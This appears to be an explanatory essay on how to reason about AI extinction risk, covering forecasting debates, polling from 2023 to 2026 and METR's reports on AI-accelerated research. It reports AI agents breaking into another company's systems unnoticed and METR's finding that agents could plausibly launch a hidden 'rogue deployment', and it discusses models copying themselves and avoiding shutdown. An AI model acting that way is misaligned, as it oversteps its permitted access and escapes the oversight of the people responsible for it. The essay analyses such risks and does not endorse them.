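Ben is more likely to see no incident than to see one, so by conservation of expected evidence, seeing none lowers his estimate a little, while an incident would raise it a lot. The small reductions add up. If five such periods passed without an incident, and each was an independent test with the same odds, his estimate would fall to about 2.5%.

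But they may not be new tests, because today's systems may be too weak to do much harm whether or not later ones will be dangerous. As with the manager's thousand harmless chatbot sessions, the worry is about later systems. If Ben gives silence a 95% chance either way, his estimate should stay at 20% however many years of it go by.

By the same reasoning, an incident involving a weak system would be no evidence of danger either. Ben could consistently treat an incident as strong evidence and the absence of incidents as weak evidence, but only if he thinks incidents are rare even in a dangerous world. If the chance of an incident were 2% in a dangerous world and 0.1% in a safe one, seeing no incident would leave his probability of danger just below 20%, while seeing one would raise it to 83%. Carlsmith can't say this because he expects warning incidents before a catastrophe, so years without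 them should reassure him at least slightly.

Ben also has to decide in advance what counts as an incident. Otherwise he could call the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents a warning if he felt worried that week, and an ordinary software failure if he didn't.

### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. One sceptic in the 2023 project compared the worried side's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Y2K is an imperfect example of a false alarm, because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand, but there are plenty of better ones.

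Using such a record requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. Even that comparison can be reassuring, as one worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans appeared.

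Nobody has a rule for choosing the right class, and one of the worried participants drew a modest conclusion from this, that people should distrust extremely confident starting points. A small calculation supports that. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that AI belongs with ordinary technologies, where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and gives 20% to the comparison with a more intelligent species, where the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then

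0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.20 ≈ 4%

To keep the total near 0.1%, the sceptic would have to be more than 99% sure that the frightening comparison is wrong. They may well be that sure, but a long list of failed prophecies isn't enough to justify their confidence, because those prophecies belong to the reassuring class and don't show that AI belongs there too.

The record of failed predictions is also subject to survivorship bias. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to record it. Any civilisation that looks back will therefore find that every such prediction failed, even if its own extinction is a year away.

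Predictions of smaller disasters can be checked afterwards because people survive to do it, and their record is mixed. The famines that some writers predicted would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s didn't happen, but the respiratory pandemic that epidemiologists had warned about for decades did. The difference probably has more to do with the forecasters' methods than with how gloomy their predictions were. A preacher who works out the date of the end of the world from scripture, and sees the date pass, has learned that the method doesn't work. But someone who gave a 10% chance of disaster by a certain year learns very little if the year passes without one, since events given a well-judged 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

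Sceptics have made predictions as well. In a 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the answers were known. One question was whether AI would by then have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

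The group that worried less about extinction was also more surprised by how fast AI improved. The tournament doesn't support concluding that they are wrong about extinction too, because people who had been more accurate on the resolved questions did not hold consistently different views about existential risk. Nor did either group consistently underestimate technology, since both expected cheaper green hydrogen than anyone has produced. The tournament also gives some support to the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, because a formula that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. But a formula that extended the current trend also beat them, and the trend in AI has been steep.

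Forecasts by people worried about AI have been unsteady. FutureSearch, whose forecasters examined the model behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tracked when three of the scenario's authors expected AI to outperform the best engineer at a leading AI company on any coding task, while being much faster and cheaper. During 2025 all three moved their dates later, towards FutureSearch's own. In early 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again. FutureSearch also reports that parts of the scenario have started to come true. This is some evidence that its authors understand AI progress, though the later parts of the scenario could still be wrong.

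### A long chain of uncertain steps

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, sceptics repeatedly cited the number of things that would all have to go wrong. One described "many steps to get from (A) now to (Z) extinction". This is a strong argument because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Someone who finds each of ten steps 80% likely, given the ones before, should put the probability of all ten at only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

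The number of steps depends on who writes the list. If someone splits a step with a probability of 80% into two, each half should get about 89% to be consistent, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. But 80% sounds reasonable for either half, and using it for both cuts the overall probability by a fifth without any reason.

A worried person can use the same method. One participant remarked that survival "looks conjunctive" as well, meaning that several things must all go right. Suppose survival requires researchers to find a way to give AI systems the right goals, every leading company to use it, governments to stop reckless companies, and all of this to happen in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success, humanity has a 41% chance of survival. Sensible-sounding steps are not enough reason to accept that figure, or a 1% risk reached the same way.

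A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* lists three ways in which AI could cause a global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars, it could speed up dangerous work in fields such as biology, or a highly capable system could escape human control. If each had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Refuting one route would not rule out the others. The routes differ in how likely they are to kill everyone, though, and the sceptics had a good point that reaching everyone would be very hard because people live in so many places.

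That point explains only part of the disagreement. When participants were asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, rather than about an existential catastrophe, the median sceptic's estimate rose to 1%, compared with 32% for the median worried participant.

A deeper form of the objection is that the probabilities along the chain mean nothing without a proper account of how AI would cause the catastrophe. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* makes this argument using poker. A good player can usefully estimate the chance that an opponent holds a certain hand, but someone who has never heard of cards would do better to ask what the rules are. On this view, we should trust a forecast about the distant future only if we know why the forecaster has been right about nearer events and have reason to think the distant ones work the same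 way. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

The missing mechanism doesn't show that the risk is small. *CSET's Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* compares the situation to rolling a die when you know only that at least one side, and at most four, have a star. The evidence supports a star coming up with a probability of at least 1/6, but leaves open a probability as high as 4/6. The gap between the two measures ignorance, which a single probability hides. The missing mechanism is a reason to keep the lower number low, but not a reason to reduce the upper one. A sceptic who quotes the lower number and a campaigner who quotes the upper one might agree about the evidence. Still, governments deciding how much to spend on AI safety need one number, or at least a rule for choosing between the two, just as someone betting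 on the die would.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Some people cannot find a flaw in the case for AI risk and still don't believe it. This position has a respectable defence, even though it looks stubborn.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when they disliked it. Alexander thinks most people are wise to lack this skill. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient world and found it convincing. The historians' rebuttals then convinced him too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He realised that a clever writer could persuade him of almost anything in a subject he didn't know, so finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was right.

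Suppose a beginner in history finds 80% of true unorthodox theories convincing, but also 60% of false ones. If he gives a theory a 1% chance of being true, a convincing book about it should raise that only to 1.3%. A historian who also finds 80% of the true theories convincing, but only 5% of the false ones, could find the same book convincing and go from 1% to 14%. The beginner who keeps his ordinary beliefs is responding to the argument correctly, even though he can't answer it.

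Many people are in the beginner's position with AI. The argument for concern uses loosely defined terms such as "intelligence" and "goals" and concerns machines that don't exist yet, so nobody has had much practice telling good versions from bad. But Alexander's defence works best when there is something trustworthy to fall back on. Readers baffled by Velikovsky can rely on historians, who almost all reject him, whereas leading AI researchers are on both sides of the debate about risk. Readers who fall back instead on the feeling that life will go on as usual are trusting a hunch that has never been tested on this question. The defence also applies to reassuring arguments, so someone who can't judge arguments about AI should be no more impressed by a brilliant essay that says the danger is imaginary than by one that says it is real.

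Ignoring strange arguments would also be a poor rule for everyone to follow. If specialists adopted it, no surprising conclusion could ever gain acceptance, however good the evidence. Beginners can safely ignore a strange argument partly because someone else is checking it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, would rather people investigate their doubts than ignore them, even though he regards AI as the most serious source of existential risk. He thinks people who use an argument to override their intuition tend to make worse choices in their daily work, because they lack a sense of which tasks matter. Voicing a doubt may also help others. If it is sound, the field needs to hear it, and if it is mistaken, people who share it can see someone work through it.

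He concedes that gut feeling deserves less trust here than in most of life. But he thinks a community that prizes explicit arguments can go too far by teaching its members to ignore whatever they can't yet put into words. For instance, someone who has organised large projects may sense that a scenario has a hundred people cooperating too smoothly, long before she can say where it would break down.

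A commenter who works full time on these risks agreed, but added that analysis can't fully settle the doubts, because the situation is too complicated for anyone to finish thinking it through. He guessed that his own picture of the problem was wrong in some important way. He said that in most jobs, such as an electrician's, somebody else has already worked out what is worth doing. People in a new field have to work it out themselves, but they can spend so long on it that they do nothing else.

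### What two months of debate changed

If sceptics and worried people disagreed because one side hadn't heard the other's arguments, a long conversation should have narrowed the disagreement. The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and had a one-to-one video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

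At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate had little to do with this slight convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had begun to respond after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

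Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. Participants and organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Even learning the answer to this question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

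The sceptics gave that finding a median chance of 1%, and the worried group gave it 25%. *METR's Progress Report (2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. This falls short of what the crux requires, since starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping one running despite a determined attempt to shut it down. But it is closer than one would expect by 2026 if the full finding had only a 1% chance of occurring by 2030.

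Each side's most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6% if several well-known safety researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the same event would not change their estimates at all. This could be group loyalty, but it could equally be sensible, because if the people whose judgement you trust most have all changed their minds, they have probably learned something.

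Longer-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. Sceptics expected the remaining few per cent to matter a great deal and robots to lag behind, and they thought society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

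The survey also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The figures are median answers, so they need not add up to 100%.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

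80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this result one of the most thought-provoking, because even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Someone who adopts the sceptics' view therefore has good reason to be less afraid for herself and her children, but not to think that AI is harmless. She also has more time, which could be a reason to wait for better evidence before doing anything expensive.

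These figures describe 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so the medians don't show what informed people think in general. The lack of change also doesn't show that arguments are useless, because the participants had already thought about the subject. Someone new to it might change their views a lot in 80 hours.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A person can accept that the risk is real, estimate it at one in a million, and still refuse to let it affect their decisions. If extinction is bad enough, multiplying its badness by one in a million gives a huge number, but many people suspect that this calculation is flawed.

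Yudkowsky calls the problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger threatens to use magic to kill 10²⁴ people in another universe unless you give him your wallet. You think there is a one in 10¹⁵ chance that he is telling the truth. But multiplying that chance by the number of lives gives a billion expected deaths, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you lower your estimate, he can raise the number of victims.

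Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good is better than a certainty of any modest good. Most people want to reject this view, but that is hard to do. Suppose a project that is certain to do some good can be swapped for one with a 99.9% chance of doing 1,000 times as much. The swap seems clearly worth making. So does the next, which again multiplies the good by 1,000 and the chance of success by 0.999. After 20,000 such swaps, the chance of doing any good is about one in 500 million. Anyone who doesn't want to end up there has to turn down one of the swaps, although each looks as attractive as the first.

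One way to stop tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dominating a decision is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, as Jones's formula does for individual lives when γ is 2. Another is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But someone who ignores every hazard with a chance below one in a million could face 100,000 separate hazards just under that limit, which together carry an almost 10% chance of disaster.

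*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* offers more practical advice. Before acting on a frightening hypothesis, we should be confident that its probability is above some definite minimum, and we should look for other hypotheses with as much at stake. The mugger's threat fails both tests, because nothing supports even his figure of one in 10¹⁵, and a stranger who would kill the same number of people if we did hand over the wallet is just as believable.

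AI risk does better on the first test, though how much better depends on whose estimate we use. With eight billion people alive, the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% implies nearly ten million expected deaths, not counting future people. Several sceptics in the project thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk would be high. Someone with that view can't dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million implies about 1,600 expected deaths, and the lowest estimate any sceptic gave at the start of the project, one in a billion, implies eight. At probabilities this low, the case for making AI risk a global priority depends on the huge number of people who might live in the future, and the worry about fanaticism is fair.

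However, the probability that matters for a choice is the chance that it makes a difference. Ben puts the danger at 20%, but his monthly payments might lower it by only one in ten billion. Multiplied by eight billion lives, that is 0.8 of a life, which could be a good return on the money, but he will almost certainly have changed nothing. It may help him to think of the payment as a share in a larger effort. If ten million payments like his would together cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the effort as a whole has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is not negligible. A taxpayer's share in a flood barrier is similarly tiny. Ben does have weaker evidence that his money helps, because engineers can test a barrier against ordinary storms, whereas he may never find out whether the research he pays for was useful.

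## Whether concern has followed the evidence since 2023

Pollsters have asked people about AI and extinction since the spring of 2023. The answers offer a rough check on whether people worry more when the evidence gets worse and less when it improves. The check is rough because, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, most surveys about AI capture a single moment, and few can be compared over several years.

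### One question over three years

In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). The share fell to 43% among 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% among 1,110 adults a year later (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). It then rose to 43% among 1,112 people in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% among 1,099 people the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

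| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Events in the months before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | OpenAI releases GPT-4; more than 1,000 technology leaders call for a six-month pause |
| November 2023 | 43% | Heads of AI companies sign a statement on extinction risk; Britain hosts the first AI safety summit |
| Late 2024 | 36% | Anthropic releases its Claude 3 models |
| March 2025 | 37% | President Trump revokes his predecessor's order on AI safety |
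| June 2025 | 43% | Anthropic releases its Claude 4 models |
| Spring 2026 | 45% | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad; OpenAI releases GPT-5 |

Polls of about 1,100 people can differ by several points through chance alone. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for its spring 2026 survey, and two surveys with that margin have to differ by about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2) before chance is an unlikely explanation. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is far too large to be chance. The six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is only just above 5.4 points, and the one-point difference between the first poll and the last could easily be chance.

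AI became more capable throughout this period. METR later measured the speed of progress at Anthropic using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Concern reached its lowest point during the earlier period, while the models were improving.

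So concern fell while AI became more capable, and after three years of rapid progress concern was back where it had started. People may still have reasoned well. Someone who already expected in 2023 that AI would soon write software and win mathematics medals learned little when it did, so by conservation of expected evidence they had little reason to change their estimate of the risk. The fall in concern is harder to justify, because it requires better news than people had expected.

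### Concern and likelihood

Answers to YouGov's question also depend on both how likely people think extinction is and how bad they think it would be. In another poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 people separately how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of human extinction was and how concerned they were about it. For AI, 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. For an act of God, 62% called it at least somewhat likely but only 42% were concerned, presumably because some believers expect God to end the world and don't worry about it.

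The answers were also inconsistent. Early in the poll, 43% said they were concerned about the human race coming to an end, but later 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction, so the second figure should not be higher. Naming a cause probably gave people something to picture, as with flight insurance against terrorism. Polls that name AI may therefore find more concern than people would mention unprompted.

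YouGov ran this poll partly to answer complaints about the first one, in which it had asked about extinction just after mentioning the pause letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov moved the question about a pause to the end and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, yet concern was again 46%. The 2023 figure therefore seems fairly solid, but the later figures may not be strictly comparable. The extinction question was the third of three in the first poll, while in spring 2026 it came at the end of a long survey, after questions about deepfakes, lost jobs and harmful weapons.

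Fewer people think extinction is likely than say they are concerned about it. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About two months earlier, YouGov had found that 45% were concerned. The two findings are compatible, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is unlikely but still worth worrying about.

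Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% named AI and also thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The other 4%, roughly two-thirds of those who named AI, did not think extinction likely and may have had jobs or data centres in mind.

The "don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and health care and still want the government to act on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Voters could agree with that statement without leaving out another issue, as they would have to do to put AI in their top two.

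### Why concern fell

Americans may have become less concerned between 2023 and late 2024 because they got used to the warnings, because they heard fewer of them, or because they had good reason to feel reassured.

By comparison, the share of American workers concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% that August and 35% in June 2025. So the decline in concern was more specific to extinction, and people did not simply tire of worrying about AI. However, workers can also judge the threat to their jobs from what happens in their own workplace, which would keep that worry steady whatever was in the news.

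If habituation caused the fall, the people who heard the most warnings should have lost their fear fastest. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This counts against a simple version of the explanation but doesn't refute it, because well-informed people may have started out more worried and then lost as much of their worry as anyone else.

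Between April and November 2023 the share of people who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, while the share who answered "not sure" fell from 13% to 11%. Some people seem to have decided that the danger was not real. If people had heard fewer warnings and forgotten about the subject, we might have expected the "not sure" share to rise. But these figures cover only the first three points of the fall in concern, and a lack of news could still explain the rest. A monthly count of news stories about AI and extinction would help to test that. If a lack of news is the explanation, concern should have fallen after the stories became rare, and fallen most among people who follow the news least closely.

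If real developments had reassured the public, they would also have lowered well-informed people's estimates of the risk, and those people should be able to say what reassured them. A few could. Three worried participants in the 2023 debate project, for example, credited the public and political response to GPT-4. Later that year, President Biden signed an order on AI safety, and governments met at the summit in Britain. But probably too few ordinary Americans followed these measures closely for them to explain a ten-point fall in concern. Concern also hardly changed in the first weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

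The passage of time could also have reassured people. In April 2023, 18% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. Those who feared that AI would end it very soon had some reason to relax by late 2024. But most of the argument for AI risk concerns systems that nobody had built yet, so a year and a half without a catastrophe is weak evidence about them.

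The most likely explanation seems to be that the pause letter and the publicity around it got people talking about extinction in the spring of 2023, and some gave an alarmed answer to a question they had hardly thought about. On this account, they gave a calmer answer eighteen months later, but not because they had gone numb or learned anything reassuring. This is a guess, because YouGov surveyed different people each time, and only repeated interviews with the same people could show who changed their minds and why.

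The recovery in 2025 may have had little to do with extinction either. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and more people also became very concerned about deepfakes and about depending on technology. Concern about extinction probably rose with these other worries, as the affect heuristic would predict. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

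### The alarm of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It was one of several such break-ins by AI agents that year. In September Coxon resigned, Hubinger repeated his warning, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls.

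Pollsters then found high levels of concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults, commissioned by *Politico* and conducted on 13–15 September, in which 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in total. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

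Comparing these figures with YouGov's 45% doesn't show that concern rose sharply over the summer, because the pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which is easier to say yes to than whether it will end the human race. *Politico* asked about the size of the risk, and someone could call the risk moderate without worrying about it. The Quinnipiac and *Politico* results differ by ten points, as much as YouGov's figure fell from 2023 to 2024, although the two polls took place within weeks of each other.

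YouGov's own question gives better evidence of a rise, though only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Everyone could read about the break-in and the warnings, so this evidence alone can't explain why only liberals became more concerned. Political identity may have made liberals more willing to accept the warnings, or conservatives more willing to dismiss them after Trump did. The split doesn't show whether liberals reacted too much or conservatives too little, because that depends on how good the events of 2026 were as evidence of danger. Monthly figures for the summer would help explain the split, since one that opened in July would have more to do with the break-in,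 and one that opened in September more to do with Coxon and Trump's reply.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov found a much wider gap later that month, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Republicans seem less inclined to choose the strongest answer. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. CBS News concluded from its September poll that views on AI did not closely follow age or party.

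### What specialists thought

AI researchers have generally put the risk lower than these headlines suggest. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. In one version of its question, the group asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

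Nearly half of the public was concerned in the same year that half of these researchers put the risk at 5% or less, but the two groups may not have disagreed much. A researcher who put the risk at 5% might well have told YouGov that she was somewhat concerned, so a poll of concern can't replace an estimate of the risk.

Evidence that AI progress is speeding up should make many specialists more concerned, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. METR published some such evidence in November 2026.

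### METR's November report

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

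The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

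Anthropic employees also told METR that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. This is much weaker evidence, because it comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It would also be puzzling that progress had only doubled if employees really were 12 times as productive.

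Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that what drives the acceleration is commercially sensitive and that revealing it might show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

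Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the report. They have some reasons to trust it. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, it disclosed that the redactions affected evidence important to its conclusions, and in May it had judged that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR can do this work only if companies give it access, and Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which they declined. The hidden evidence is not necessarily alarming, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

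Mother Jones collected statements that some very alarmed specialists made in the weeks around the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, now seemed likely in 2027, and added, "I am scared, sad, and angry." Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that if the feedback loop of AI building better AI ran its course, the resulting systems could easily overpower humanity.

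According to Mother Jones, the idea that someone could overthrow the government as early as May 2027 is still an outlier, and most people who fear AI expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. But the statements do reflect a general trend, because people who already feared an AI takeover have quickly become much more alarmed. These people form a small community. Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married to each other, so their warnings should not count as two independent ones. Cotra said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

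One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much". Others had better evidence to point to when OpenAI published its own research, with richer data, shortly afterwards. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the speed of its models' progress, although its staff found AI very useful and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Critics also noted that recent progress had come with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. (METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but progress could still slow if that growth stopped.)

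Suppose a specialist puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, a fivefold difference like the panel's, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 6%. If METR's report makes her 75% sure that progress will be rapid, her estimate should rise to 8%:

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08

Even if she became certain that progress would be rapid, her estimate would rise only to 10%. To justify a bigger increase, the report would have to change what she thinks will happen when progress is rapid, and it contains little about whether companies can control the resulting systems. But it could reasonably change her plans more than her estimate. If she had expected the dangerous period to begin in 2035 and now expects it in 2028, there is much less time to prepare.

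Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the situation grim but barely changed his mind. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He pointed out that people inside the companies had been warning for months that their private information was frightening, and that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. He thought anyone who changed their mind substantially in November had made a mistake earlier.

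That is probably true of people who had heard those warnings and ignored them, but others could reasonably have been surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, another specialist, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so a figure of 1.9 would give him good reason to change his mind. But METR found a figure of 1.4 when it included every developer's models, which is not far above the range he expected.

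### An evening at Harvard

People can also become more worried without any news. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

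The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Those 89 people were about half of an audience that had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, so their views beforehand were very different from those of the public or AI researchers. They answered anonymously but may still have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The speaker also co-wrote the report of the results. Kestin and Soares surveyed people only that evening, so their results can't show whether the change lasted.

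The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Newcomers may have learned more because the arguments were new to them, or they may have been worse at spotting flaws in them. The results fit both explanations, and ten experts are too few to tell us much.

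By conservation of expected evidence, an audience that knows a speaker will argue for danger should not expect to leave more worried on average. But the Harvard audience all heard the same talk, so if it was better than they had expected, many of them could reasonably have become more worried. A talk by an equally able sceptic might have reversed that change. The participants in the 2023 debate project, who heard both sides for weeks, hardly changed their views.

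### Capability, misbehaviour and safeguards

Evidence about AI risk may concern what systems can do, whether they act against their makers' wishes, or how well people can prevent and contain the harm. These are different parts of the argument for worry, so someone could reasonably become more worried about one and less about another.

Public concern has not followed capability. Ordinary users could see a great deal of progress between 2023 and 2026, but general attitudes to AI changed slowly, even in the later part of that period. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a year later the figure was 52%, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Part of the reason may be that most people can't see the latest systems. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that progress appears to speed up only when one counts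 models that companies use internally and have not released. Specialists have responded more to capability, as their alarm in November shows, although they disagreed about how much capabilities had changed.

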